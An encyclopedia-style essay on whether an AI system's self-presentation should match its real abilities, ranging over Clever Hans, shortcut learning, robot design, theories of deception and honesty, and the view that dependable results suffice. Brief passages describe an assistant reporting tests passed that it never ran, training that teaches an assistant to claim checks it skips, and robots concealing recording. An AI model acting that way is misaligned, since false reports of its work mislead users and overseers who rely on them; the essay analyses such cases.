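# Whether an AI system's self-presentation should match the abilities behind its outputs

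## What an AI system conveys about its abilities, and what it can do

People judge what an AI system can do partly from direct statements, such as an assistant's claim that it can read photographs, and partly from less direct signals, such as a confident tone, a page of displayed reasoning, a human name, or eyes on a robot's head. Self-presentation here means everything about a system that leads people to believe something about its abilities. The resulting impression can overstate or understate those abilities. Philosophers, engineers and companies disagree about how closely the impression should match the abilities, and about what counts as a good match. The same problem arose before computers, in a well-documented case involving a horse.

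### Clever Hans

Wilhelm von Osten, a retired mathematics teacher in Berlin, spent about four years giving his horse Hans lessons in arithmetic, reading and music. By 1904 he was showing the results daily, free of charge. Hans answered by tapping a forefoot and by nodding or shaking his head. When a visitor asked for the sum of two fifths and a half, Hans tapped nine and then ten, for nine tenths. He told the time to the minute, spelled words using a numbered table of letters, and identified the note that spoiled a chord. Experienced educators put him at the level of a child of thirteen or fourteen. He also answered strangers while von Osten was away, which made a trick seem unlikely. In September 1904 a group that included a circus manager, a zoo director and two professors watched for signals and found none.

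One of the professors, the psychologist Carl Stumpf, then led a longer investigation, and his co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments. Pfungst explains in *Clever Hans* (1911) that if Hans worked out the answers himself, it should not matter whether anyone else present knew them. So Pfungst compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody did, alternating the two so that a tired or moody horse could not account for the difference. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the total. In a separate series, Pfungst put large blinders on Hans to hide the questioner, who stood at the horse's side.

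| Task | Condition | Trials | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals | Questioner knew the answer | 42 | 98% |
| Reading numerals | Nobody present knew it | 49 | 8% |
| Finding a written word | Questioner knew its place | 14 | 100% |
| Finding a written word | Questioner did not know its place | 12 | 0% |
| Adding two whispered numbers | Questioner knew the total | 31 | 94% |
| Adding two whispered numbers | Nobody present knew it | 31 | 10% |
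| Tapping a number, with blinders | Hans saw the questioner | 56 | 89% |
| Tapping a number, with blinders | Hans did not see the questioner | 35 | 6% |

In another eleven trials with blinders, the observers could not tell whether Hans had caught a glimpse, because he strained and tore at the lines to get one. He answered correctly in 18% of them.

Hans therefore needed to see a person who knew the answer. Pfungst found the reason by watching von Osten. The questioner bent his head and trunk slightly forward after asking a question, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the number the questioner was waiting for, his tension eased, his head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. The movement was so small that even the circus manager had missed it. Pfungst then gave the signals on purpose. He asked Hans to add three and four but stayed bent forward until the fourteenth tap, and Hans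 tapped fourteen. Twenty-six trials of this kind had similar results.

As far as the investigators could judge, von Osten was sincere. When the horse failed the first trials with blinders, he was astonished and then furious with it, but by the next day he believed in its intelligence as firmly as before. Pfungst himself had given the signals for some time without noticing, and the horse had answered him correctly.

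Hans himself had a real ability, which spectators mistook for a different one. He could detect movements that trained human observers missed and keep his attention on them through a long count, accurately and from up to three and a half metres away. This was arguably more surprising than anything circus training would lead people to expect.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, which is what a system does on a given occasion, from competence, which is the ability behind it. Noam Chomsky drew the distinction in 1965 between using a language and knowing it, and *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applied it to machines. Saying that a machine has "knowledge" might seem to beg the question, so *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) offers a more neutral wording. It defines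 performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and one who knows the material can panic and perform badly.

A system's competence is worth knowing about because it determines where the system's outputs will stay correct. The horse Hans was competent at reading posture, which explains his whole record. He was right when a questioner who knew the answer stood in view a few steps away, and wrong on the same sums otherwise. A visitor who thought he could do arithmetic would have wrongly expected him to succeed on easy problems and fail on hard ones.

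A claim of competence therefore covers more than the tested cases. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, treat it as a claim about a family of problems under one rule, including larger and reworded ones. The problems they use are very simple. A model reads a shuffled list of statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and answers a yes-or-no question about the two people at the ends of the line. It then gets the same problem with some statements reworded, such as "Bob is behind Amy". With 1,024 people in the line, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right 77.5% of the time on the original wording, but it got both wordings right in only 56.8% of pairs.

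The newer GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning effort, was almost perfect up to that length. At 2,048 people it scored 94% on one wording and 65% on the other, though that test also changed other features of the presentation, so length alone may not explain the lower scores. Although a finite test like this can expose a failure, passing it would not establish that a model can solve the whole family of problems.

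The opposite error is to read every failure as a missing ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that cannot reply in the format a psychological test requires but assigns a higher probability to the correct ending than to the wrong one. Millière and Rathkopf describe a similar gap in grammar. Models often do worse when an experimenter asks them which of two sentences is better English than when the experimenter compares the probabilities they assign to the sentences. According to *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a failure counts against an ability only if there is no equally good explanation of the failure on which the system has the ability.

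A system can also be competent while using an unfamiliar method. Millière and Rathkopf imagine a network that has learned a general procedure for addition quite unlike the one people use. This network can add, whereas a giant table of memorised sums can't, however many of its entries are right, because it can't answer a sum outside the table. They care about how general and flexible the procedure is, not whether it resembles human thinking.

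### Shortcuts

Machine learning models can use tricks like Hans's. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the word "shortcut" for a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails in more demanding conditions. The paper gives the example of rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling subtle colours apart, despite their poor colour vision, but were actually smelling the paint. Once the experimenters controlled for odour, the rats no longer seemed able to distinguish the colours.

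A hypothetical example shows why shortcuts are hard to notice. A hospital tests two programs that sort referral letters into urgent and routine. The 200 test letters, half of them urgent, all come from one clinic whose doctors nearly always put urgent cases on red-bordered paper. Of the 100 urgent letters, 96 have the border, and so do 4 of the routine ones. One program classifies letters by the symptoms they describe and misjudges 4 urgent and 4 routine letters. The other checks only for the border and also misjudges 4 of each. Both score 96%.

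Then a second clinic joins, and its doctors use plain paper for everything. On 200 of its letters, again half urgent, the program that goes by symptoms still gets 192 right. The program that goes by the border finds no borders, so it classifies every letter as routine, getting 100 right but missing every urgent patient.

Testing more letters from the original clinic, even 20,000 of them, would have produced the same tie. Only letters in which the border and the symptoms disagree can show a difference between the programs, and the test pile held very few of those. The border is an incidental cue. A shortcut is a rule that relies on such a cue, so it works on the usual cases but fails when someone removes or changes the cue. A Clever Hans effect occurs when people don't notice the cue and mistake the success for the ability they meant to test. Whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends partly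 on what someone wanted it to do, since looking at the border would be the right method for a hospital that wanted to count red-bordered forms.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend that observers should not, by default, credit a system with a high-level ability if a shortcut would adequately explain its success. This default applies until someone runs a test that can distinguish the two. Millière and Rathkopf object that researchers are careful about inferring competence from success but much less careful about inferring its absence from failure. The two positions are compatible once good tests exist, and experimenters have since built many for image and language models. They conflict mostly before such tests are available, when a developer has to decide what to tell users about a system nobody fully understands.

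### The channels of self-presentation

Users form beliefs about an AI system from the system itself as well as from its developers. *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher's article on the ethics of deceptive robots, counts speech, behaviour and physical appearance among the signals by which a robot can create a false impression. A slightly finer division is useful for discussing assistants and robots together.

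An AI system conveys its abilities most explicitly through claims about them, such as a message that it can read handwriting or cannot open links. It also reports work done on a particular occasion, and these reports can be false even when the system has the ability. For example, a coding assistant that can run a set of tests may report that they passed when it never ran them. Some models also display reasoning as steps before or alongside an answer, and readers will naturally assume that these steps show how the system reached the answer. Tone conveys how far to rely on all of this, whether through a stated probability or just the absence of words like "perhaps". The system's name, voice and body also suggest what it can do, and a designer usually settles these long before anyone uses the system.

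Hans's tapping had something like a tone. After the last count he sometimes added an energetic tap with his left foot, which looked like certainty. He tapped faster when the answer was a large number, and spectators took this as a sign that he knew he had a long count ahead. Sometimes he began to lower a hoof and then drew it back, as though he had caught himself about to make a mistake. These details made him seem to be thinking, but Pfungst traced them, like the answers themselves, to the questioner's movements. Hans added the left-foot tap when the questioner had not quite straightened up, tapped faster the further the questioner leaned forward, and drew back his hoof when the questioner's head moved slightly late.

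A robot's body can by itself affect how competent people think the robot is. In *Calm beats cute*, a study of companion robots for breathing exercises, participants gave average competence ratings of 3.75 to a humanoid design with a meditative look, 3.45 to a cartoonish humanoid, and 3.28 to a machine-like version. The overall effect of design on perceived competence was small, and a more human look raised ratings of warmth more than ratings of competence. Participants found the two humanoids equally human-like, so the meditative design's advantage probably came from looking suited to the job.

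### Three senses in which self-presentation can match

A system's self-presentation can match its abilities in three senses, because it raises different kinds of expectations. It matches in reliability if the system succeeds as often, and over as wide a range of cases, as it leads people to expect. It matches in method if the system reached its answer in the way it states or implies. It matches in faculties if the system has the powers its manner suggests, such as seeing, remembering or understanding.

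An AI system can convey its reliability accurately while misdescribing its method. For example, an assistant that finds termination clauses in contracts might tell a lawyer that it has read the whole document and that the lawyer should expect about two misses in every hundred contracts. If it does miss two in a hundred, across every kind of contract the lawyer sends, its claim about reliability is accurate, even if it only searches for a dozen phrases and reads the sentences around them. A different assistant might describe its method accurately but mislead the lawyer about its reliability. It might explain truthfully that it only searches for phrases, but so confidently that the lawyer expects almost no misses, and then overlook one clause in five.

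Whether a reception robot has the abilities it appears to have is separate from how reliably it meets visitors' expectations. Suppose the robot has large painted eyes and turns its head towards whoever comes through the door, but has no camera and locates people through pressure sensors under the floor. If visitors expect only that it will face them, it meets that expectation every time, even though it lacks the sight that its eyes suggest. A working camera behind the eyes would bring its abilities closer to its appearance, but it could still be unreliable. For example, its greeting by name might lead regular visitors to expect it to recognise them, when in the evening light it calls half of them by the wrong name.

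The senses are separate, but they affect one another. A visitor who believes that the painted eyes work may hold up a written note and wait for a reply. The false impression about the robot's faculties has then become a false expectation about its reliability, because it led the visitor to think the robot could do more things. The lawyer runs a similar risk with the phrase-searching assistant. If a firm starts drafting its contracts in unusual language, the rate of misses could rise far above two in a hundred without warning. One of the main disputes is whether a mismatch in method or faculties matters apart from such effects.

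Some evidence suggests that researchers can measure reliability and method separately. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) has language models choose interventions, such as lowering the learning rate of a training run, and state what the change will do. It scores the success of the intervention separately from the accuracy of the stated hypothesis, which can reveal when a model succeeds with a wrong hypothesis or fails with a correct one. This is close to the distinction between reliability and method, but not the same, because a model might explain the training run correctly and still have picked its intervention for some other reason.

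### Deception, and misleading without intent

Danaher sorts robotic deception by what the false signal is about. External state deception concerns something outside the robot, as when a diagnostic robot misleads a patient about his health to sell him treatment. In superficial state deception, the robot signals a capacity or inner state that it lacks, as when it appears to look at someone but cannot see. In hidden state deception, the robot conceals a capacity or inner state that it has, as when it turns its eyes away while a concealed camera keeps recording. This robot's eyes may also work, so a robot can hide one capacity without faking another. Danaher gives the superficial and hidden kinds very different moral weight, and doubts that the superficial kind is usually deception.

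Definitions of deception differ in what they require besides a false belief. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses a definition from Ward and colleagues with three conditions: the deceiver intentionally causes another agent's decision or action, that agent believes something false, and the deceiver does not believe it to be true. A true statement or a strategic omission can meet all three, so the definition does not require a lie. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, defines deception by its effects rather than by intentions. The system's signals must lead the receiver to false beliefs and to actions that benefit the system. Danaher does not require conscious intent either, but the signal must serve some ulterior end, which may be the robot's own or that of a third party such as its manufacturer.

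Nobody has reason to think that Hans meant the spectators to believe anything, so under the definition from Ward and colleagues he deceived no one. By the survey's standard he arguably did, because his tapping produced a false belief that kept him supplied with bread and carrots. The choice between these definitions matters little to a person deciding whether to rely on a system, since the person's expectation is equally false either way. The term "self-presentation" applies under both definitions because it includes signals with no intention or benefit behind them.

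A false impression of this kind can arise from ordinary behaviour. A trainer rewards right answers, and the learner picks up whatever produces them in training. Hans learned to respond to the movement of a person's head. The audience then assumes that the learner understands the subject, because a person who adds fractions correctly has usually learned about fractions. Pfungst concluded that Hans's responses were in all probability an unintended by-product of von Osten's honest attempt to educate the horse.

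A designer who gives a robot round eyes because they look friendly may leave its users convinced that it can see. Training can similarly mislead an AI assistant's users. If the people who rate its replies during training prefer ones that mention a careful check, the assistant may learn to mention checks more often, whether or not it carries them out.

People's good faith does not correct the error and can prolong it. When Hans failed trials in which nobody knew the answer, von Osten said that the horse could sense a questioner's ignorance, lost respect for him, and answered wrongly for fun.

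## The view that signals should match abilities

Designers can choose many of the signals that robots and assistants give, whereas nobody designed Hans's tapping to look like arithmetic. On the matching view, designers should choose signals that lead people to expect exactly what the system can do. Some supporters mainly want to protect vulnerable users, while others want machines that people can work with easily or have good reason to trust.

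### The British rule on deceptive design

In September 2010, two British research councils, including the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), held a meeting on robots and society. The participants wrote five rules, which appeared online in 2011 and were formally published in *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016). The rules address people who design, sell and use robots, because the group regarded robots as tools that cannot bear responsibility. Under the fourth rule, nobody should design a robot "in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users", and a robot's "machine nature should be transparent".

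Boden and colleagues had robot pets in mind. A robot pet can comfort someone who cannot keep an animal, but once the owner is attached to it, the manufacturer could claim that it has needs and charge for meeting them. The group did not object to the comfort, and they thought it acceptable, sometimes even desirable, for a robot to seem intelligent. But they wanted anyone who owns or deals with a robot to be able to "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, and find out what it really is. They suggested bar codes on robots, or a public register of what each robot does.

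The rule therefore requires less than full matching. A robot could give a false impression to everyone who meets it and still comply, as long as they could look up the truth and nobody used the impression to exploit them. The group's version for the general public leaves out transparency and forbids only exploiting vulnerable users through an illusion of emotions and intent.

People can form false beliefs without anyone meaning to deceive them, as Hans's audience did. A rule that covered only intentional deception would therefore miss cases where a manufacturer misled people without meaning to. For example, some care homes give baby dolls to people with dementia to bring back memories of parenthood. The makers meant the dolls as children's toys, but some residents take them for real babies, try to feed them, and give up their own beds so that the dolls can sleep.

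On this argument, whether a deception of this kind is wrong depends on the harm it is likely to cause. The doll may do the resident good, so not every such deception is wrong. But if a robot seems to understand children, someone may leave it in charge of them, though it may be unable to tell a child picking up scissors for a craft project from one about to push them into a toaster. A developer who should have foreseen this is partly responsible, whatever they intended.

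### Justified trust

Matching also matters to people who are not especially vulnerable. In *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*, Malle, Fischer and colleagues treat trust as a set of expectations, for example that someone is competent or sincere. They argue that trust in a machine is justified only if people understand what it can and cannot do. Trusting a robot because of its kind face is therefore unjustified, even if the robot happens to perform well.

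Among people, social signals are usually evidence of an underlying ability. A listener who looks where a speaker is pointing is probably following what the speaker says. A simple program can make a robot turn its head in the same way without understanding the instructions. People who think the robot understands then credit it with other abilities too, because they assume that abilities occur together as they do in humans. Malle and colleagues give the example of a robot that says "Hi, how are you?" but may not be able to recognise speech at all. A robot that tutors a child may be unable to notice that the child is choking. A developer can therefore be accurate about every ability the robot displays and still leave people with false beliefs about its other abilities.

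Telling people the truth may not be enough to prevent this. Few users read manuals. In one experiment that Malle and colleagues describe, participants took the visual perspective of a very humanlike robot even after hearing that it was a wax figure. In another, children who had been shown that a robot was mechanical treated it just as socially as children who hadn't.

They therefore recommend that designers leave out signals that overstate a robot's abilities and add humanlike features only once the robot has the matching abilities. The Roomba vacuum cleaner roughly followed this approach. Later models replaced beeped error codes with spoken messages and random wandering with navigation by simple maps, so owners had to revise their idea of the machine only slightly. SoftBank's humanoid Pepper, by contrast, launched with arms, a head that tracked people, and marketing about an "emotional engine",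 although Malle and colleagues say it had no internal model of emotion. They would have started with a less humanlike robot that could follow a person's gaze, and advertised emotions only after the robot could recognise them.

Small steps in design can produce large changes in what people expect. A car can take over driving a little at a time, but at some point the driver becomes a passenger, who may read or fall asleep. Malle and colleagues accept that gradual design would not prevent this jump.

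### Mismatched partners

Another argument for matching comes from research on speech. *Is Spoken Language All-or-Nothing?* (2016), by the speech scientist Roger Moore, cites a survey in which 13% of respondents used a voice assistant such as Siri every day, while 46% had tried one once and given up. Moore attributes this pattern to a "habitability gap". A system that accepts a handful of fixed commands is easy to learn. As it accepts more kinds of request, it becomes more useful, until users can no longer tell what they can say to it and usability collapses. A natural human voice makes the problem worse because it leads people to talk as they would to another person.

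Huang and Moore (2022), in *Is honesty the best policy for mismatched partners?*, say that to talk to each other successfully, people need some shared knowledge and experience, similar communication skills, and a memory of earlier conversations. Partners who differ greatly in these respects, such as an adult and a baby or a person and a dog, are mismatched. They can still interact well. Adults simplify their speech for babies, and people and dogs cooperate very effectively within a narrow range of tasks. But people can make these adjustments only after noticing that they are necessary. The mismatch is obvious with a dog, but an AI system's humanlike face and voice can hide it.

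Moore's solution is to design the whole system around its weakest component. If a robot understands speech poorly, it should have a robotic voice, because a human one would raise expectations that the rest of the system can't meet. Moore (2019) adds in *A 'Canny' Approach to Spoken Language Interfaces* that a device's size should determine the length of the vocal tract its voice suggests, its material should determine the timbre, and its cognitive abilities should determine how complex its sentences are.

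He also connects the problem to the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at machines that look almost human. In the mathematical model he uses, people rely on several cues at once to sort what they meet into categories, such as human or machine, and feel uneasy when the cues point to different categories. *Whither the Priors for (Vocal) Interactivity?* (2022) draws the same conclusion about the weakest component, but says that researchers don't yet have the theory to turn the model into design criteria.

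Moore suspected in 2016 that a general-purpose conversational machine might be impossible, but people now hold long, open-ended conversations with language models. The advice to design around the weakest component still applies, but it gives stranger results. A current home robot might converse very well and be unable to see a staircase. Giving it crude speech to match its eyesight would waste a useful ability and create another mismatch, because people would underestimate its command of language. It seems better to match each signal to the ability people infer from it, though the bundling that Malle and colleagues describe makes this difficult.

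Huang and Moore call the signals they want "honest", a term from biology for signals that are reliable because an animal cannot fake them. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a designer can give any robot any voice, so a robot's signals are honest only if people design them to be.

### Form alignment

van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, offer a procedure for making these choices in autonomous robots. They distinguish a robot's medium from its form. The medium is whatever the robot uses to interact with its surroundings, such as wheels, a gripper or a voice, and it determines what the robot can do. The form is what its appearance and labels lead people to expect. Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot Atlas, for example, looks like a person but can move its joints in more ways than a person can, so it can stand up in ways that no human could. Someone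 standing near it might feel safe from a movement that it could easily make.

Form alignment means making a robot's form and medium match, and a designer can change either. The designer can remove misleading features, such as eyes that cannot see, a human voice, or the label "friend", or can add or restrict abilities until they fit the form. If some mismatch is unavoidable, the designer should use demonstrations and explicit descriptions to show people how the form differs from the abilities.

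Suppose a home robot carries dishes around a flat on a tray. It has two glass eyes with moving lids but no camera, and it navigates with a laser scanner at ankle height. Its owner hangs a heavy bag from a door handle, level with the tray. She assumes the robot will see the bag and go round it, but it drives into the bag and drops the dishes.

The manufacturer could remove the eyes and put a strip of light around the base to show where the scanner is. The owner would have much less reason to expect the robot to detect anything at waist height. The change is cheap and works for visitors who know nothing about the robot, but it makes the robot look less friendly, and people may no longer know where to look when they talk to it.

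The manufacturer could instead put cameras behind the eyes. Simple obstacle detection would protect the dishes, but the owner might hold up two medicine bottles and ask which one to take. According to van Lier and colleagues, the abilities should fit the form much as they do in whatever the form imitates. A robot with humanlike eyes should presumably read labels and recognise faces about as well as a person does. Cameras that could also see in the dark would create a new mismatch, because the owner would not expect the robot to watch her with the lights off.

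If thousands of these robots are already in people's homes, the manufacturer may have to rely on explanation. While the owner watches, a technician could hold a cushion in front of the robot's eyes and let the robot bump into it, then put a box on the floor and let the robot stop. This would probably teach her more than a warning in the manual. But her grandchildren won't have seen the demonstration, and the wax-figure experiment suggests that she may keep reacting to the eyes herself. Explanation is therefore the weakest remedy and makes sense mainly when the others are unavailable. Van Lier and colleagues also want developers to disclose and justify any remaining risk, and to withhold the robot if they cannot credibly limit that risk.

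They leave systems based on language models to future work, but the steps seem to apply to those systems too. If an assistant keeps no memory between conversations, its developer could stop it from using phrases like "as you told me last week", give it a memory, or show users that each conversation starts fresh.

### Honesty and the listener's stakes

For assistants, whose signals are mostly words, a theory of honest speech may be more useful than a theory of form. In *Honesty and Its Limits*, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) define an act as honest towards someone to the extent that it gives that person objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate in whatever they are doing together. It is dishonest to the extent that it gives objective reasons for distrust. Objective reasons are those that a fully informed and well-meaning bystander would take into account when advising the person.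 A successful trick may increase the victim's trust, but it is still dishonest because the bystander would count it as a reason for distrust.

This definition covers more than false statements. In one of their examples, Saint Athanasius is rowing along a river when he meets his persecutors, who don't recognise him and ask where Athanasius is. "Not far away", he replies, and rows on. His answer is true and he believes it, but it leaves out what the questioners needed. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues conclude that honest speech means cooperative speech in the philosopher Paul Grice's sense, which requires speakers to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear.

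They add a maxim called Consideration to Grice's maxims. Under it, a speaker should not assert something if they have reason to believe that the listener would not want to rely on it, given the stakes and the quality of the speaker's evidence. Their example is Norma, a careful person who has read the forecast and believes that it won't rain. Bob asks her about the weather because he is planning a hike that would be dangerous in the rain. Norma's belief is reasonable, and she could act on it herself if she had little at stake. But she knows that she is sometimes wrong and that Bob would not risk his safety on a belief like hers, so she should not simply tell him that it won't rain. She could tell him that if he only wanted to know whether to take an umbrella on a short walk.

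Suppose a tenant asks an assistant how long she has to appeal against an eviction, and it answers fluently that she has 28 days. The assistant gets 95 in every 100 questions of this kind right, but it can't tell which five it gets wrong. An error rate of one in twenty would hardly matter if she were settling an argument with a friend, but she plans to spend three weeks looking for a lawyer, and if the real limit is 14 days she could lose her home. If she had known the error rate, she would have phoned the court first.

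If an assistant has information about her plans and its own error rate, giving the bare answer would violate Consideration, even in the 95 cases where the answer is right. It could still answer by saying that the limit is probably 28 days, that it gets about one such question in twenty wrong, and that she should confirm the date with the court today. The fluent wording makes the bare answer worse because many people would take it as a sign that the speaker had checked.

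Honesty in this sense does not guarantee that a system's signals match its reliability. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues imagine a general who tells her king that they will win a battle because her oracle predicted it. She is honest if she believes that the king would also want to rely on oracles, however bad the oracle is. An assistant could likewise be honest while relying on a poor source that it wrongly treats as good. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues also limit honesty to systems that are appropriate to treat as persons, so for other systems the duty would have to fall on the people responsible for them.

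### Concealed abilities

If signals should match abilities, designers should not hide abilities either. People decide what to say and do in front of a machine partly by what they think it can perceive. Danaher considers hiding abilities especially serious in companion robots, where he regards it as a form of betrayal.

Danaher's argument uses the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin and thick relations. A purchase is a thin relation, with limited duties that a contract can set out. Friendship and family are thick relations, which rest on shared history and a sense of belonging and bring duties of loyalty. Betrayal gives someone good reason to reconsider what a thick relation meant, and it usually involves a third party, as when a husband has an affair. He argues that people can have thick relations with some robots, because companies sell these robots as companions and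 the robots share their users' daily lives.

Suppose the robot that averts its eyes while secretly recording is a companion and sends its manufacturer, the third party, a video of its owner undressing. The owner then has reason to reconsider every evening she spent with it. A robot barista with a hidden camera would also wrong its customers, but it would not betray them, because they have little relationship with it. This difference may explain why secret recording seems worse when a companion does it than when a phone does. The betrayal also makes the practice harder to excuse, since other benefits do not easily outweigh a duty of loyalty.

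This argument is a problem for anyone who thinks a robot's displays of affection are fake, because it is hard to see how the recording could betray a friendship that was never real. Danaher acknowledges this, but he denies that such displays are deceptive merely because a robot produces them. Supporters of matching who disagree with him can use the trust-based definition instead. The averted eyes misled the owner about what she could safely do in front of the robot. That is a reason for distrust whether or not the two were friends, and even if a robot can't be dishonest, since the company that built it can be.

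### Do people see minds in everything anyway?

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that people attribute mental states even to animated geometric shapes. If people do this with a moving triangle, removing a robot's eyes may do little to stop its owner from treating it as a person.

One reply is that people can see a mind in something without having definite expectations of it. A family may name their vacuum cleaner and feel sorry for it when it gets stuck, without expecting it to read their post. Malle and colleagues report that a torso, arms and fingers suggest abilities such as perceiving and communicating, whereas skin, eyelashes and clothes suggest feelings and a moral sense. By choosing such features, designers can therefore change what people expect of machines, even if they cannot stop people from humanising them.

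Huang and Moore argue that the objection supports their view. If people will respond socially to almost any form, a robot doesn't need a human face to engage them, so designers lose less by leaving it out. This seems right for engagement in general, but it doesn't show that a faceless robot would comfort a lonely person as well as one with a face.

The objection succeeds against a very strict version of matching, which no designer could meet because it requires that no user ever form a false belief about a machine. A more plausible version requires designers to remove the false expectations they can predict and prevent. Even this takes research, since Malle and colleagues describe the evidence about which signals produce which expectations as sparse and often specific to particular robots.

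### Do signals have a fixed meaning?

A signal can match an ability only if it means something definite, and many signals don't. A smile may express happiness or just politeness. Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, whose work Danaher discusses, argue that emotional cues help two parties coordinate, and that people react to them without first forming a belief about the other's inner state. On this account, whether a cue is true or false depends on how well it serves the relationship, so a robot's smile doesn't have to express happiness, and a person who smiles back has not made a mistake.

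Supporters of matching can accept much of this and still infer what people expect from how they behave. The visitor who holds a written note up to the reception robot's painted eyes evidently expects it to see, whatever eyes may mean in general. Researchers can compare such expectations with what the robot can do. This works well for sight, hearing and memory, but less well for feelings, because someone who enjoys a robot's smile may do nothing that shows whether they think it has feelings.

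A signal also does not have to be right every time. Drawing on biology, Huang and Moore note that honest signals are useful if they are correct "on average". Suppose a robot's microphone is on 19 out of every 20 times it raises its head. People who wait for the head to rise before speaking will nearly always speak while the microphone is on. However, a good average can hide a bad result for one group. If the same robot rarely understands children, its raised head will regularly mislead them, and children are among the users the EPSRC rule is meant to protect.

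The trust-based definition also allows one signal to mean different things to different people. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues describe three friends who go climbing together, one of whom, Bella, is always 15 minutes late. Moritz announces that they will meet at 16:15, and Kin knows from an earlier conversation that he means 16:30. His announcement is honest towards Kin but dishonest towards Bella. A speaker can therefore be honest even when meanings vary, provided the speaker knows who is listening and how they will understand the words.

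With AI assistants this is often unclear. People use the same assistant as a friend, a lawyer and a therapist, sometimes within one conversation. "You should be fine" is comfort from a friend but advice from a lawyer. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues accept that there may be no definite standard for what counts as honest while these roles remain unsettled.

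## The view that dependable results are enough

The results view holds AI systems to the same standard as calculators. An accountant can use a calculator without knowing how it adds. Calculators don't add the way people do, but nobody calls them misleading, because they get the sums right. On this view, an AI system presents itself well enough if it is as reliable as it leads people to expect. A mismatch between the methods or faculties it appears to have and those it actually has matters only if it makes people expect results they won't get.

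### People's own explanations

People are often wrong about their own methods. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one furthest to the right and 12% the one furthest to the left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their judgments using a plausible theory of what causes such judgments, rather than by observing how they made them.

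If a self-presentation were acceptable only when it accurately described the speaker's method, much ordinary human talk would be unacceptable. A doctor's explanation of how she reached a diagnosis may be partly reconstructed afterward, but patients still sensibly rely on her if she is usually right.

The comparison has limits. People who choose stockings on impulse may not know why, but people who add on paper can usually report their steps. Patients also know much about how doctors fail, because doctors are people with similar training. They can be fairly sure that a doctor who has diagnosed a thousand cases won't start failing because the clinic changed the colour of its paper. Nobody has that background knowledge about a new AI system, so people have to rely more on its track record.

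### Danaher's defence of superficial signals

Appearing to have faculties it lacks seems harder to excuse in an AI system than appearing to use a method it doesn't, since a robot that acts as if it cares may feel nothing. Danaher argues that such a robot usually isn't deceiving anyone.

1. A robot's signal is deceptive only if it violates the expectations people normally attach to such a signal, usually by being false or misleading, and serves some ulterior end.
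2. Nobody can observe another's mind directly. Danaher knows that he loves his partner because he feels it, but she has to go by his behaviour.
3. Other evidence, such as whether something has a brain or is made of living tissue, does not outweigh behaviour that is complete and consistent.
4. So if a robot's behaviour completely and consistently suggests a feeling or capacity, people are warranted in believing that it is genuine, at least when they decide how to treat the robot.
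5. So a signal is not false merely because a robot gives it. It is deceptive only if it conflicts with the robot's other signals.

Danaher calls the position in the fourth step "ethical behaviourism". It is a claim about evidence and leaves open what minds are. He defends the third premise with the case of people who lack much of the usual brain tissue because of hydrocephalus but behave like anyone else, and whose feelings nobody doubts after seeing a scan. He thinks that even if doctors found a person who behaved normally with no brain tissue at all, it would be hard to dismiss what that person expressed.

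The words "complete" and "consistent" make the test demanding. To judge whether a robot can see, an observer should check whether it can describe her clothes or whether its gaze follows her around the room, because painted eyes are no evidence of sight. If a robot passed every such check, it would do whatever people expect of a robot that sees. A robot with the faculties it appears to have would therefore also be as reliable as it appears over a very wide range of behaviour. This supports the results view, although Danaher doesn't hold that view and still condemns robots that hide their capacities.

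The last step seems the weakest. A belief can be warranted and false, as when a shopkeeper accepts an excellent forged banknote. A manufacturer may also have better evidence than the user. If its engineers wrote a script that plays "I missed you" whenever the front door opens, they know why the robot says it. Danaher could answer that the script would show up as incomplete behaviour, because the robot would say the same thing to a burglar. That answer works for a crude script, but less well for a system trained on a vast amount of human writing, which could produce suitable expressions of longing in nearly any situation whether or not it felt anything.

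Danaher also says people should err on the side of including too many beings in their moral concern. This is a good reason to treat a robot kindly, but not evidence that its signals are accurate.

### Trust and reliance

Many AI systems are closer to tools than to companions, and philosophers' work on trust suggests that people are entitled to expect less from tools. Richard Holton describes relying on something as acting on the supposition that it will do what one needs. A climber with only one rope may rely on it without much confidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers think trust is reliance with something added, but disagree about what.

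Annette Baier illustrates the difference between trust and reliance with Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. Baier thinks trust also requires relying on a person's goodwill. Katherine Hawley instead thinks that to trust someone to do something is to believe they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. She imagines a colleague who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. The others may come to rely on the sandwiches, but they have no right to feel betrayed on a day without any.

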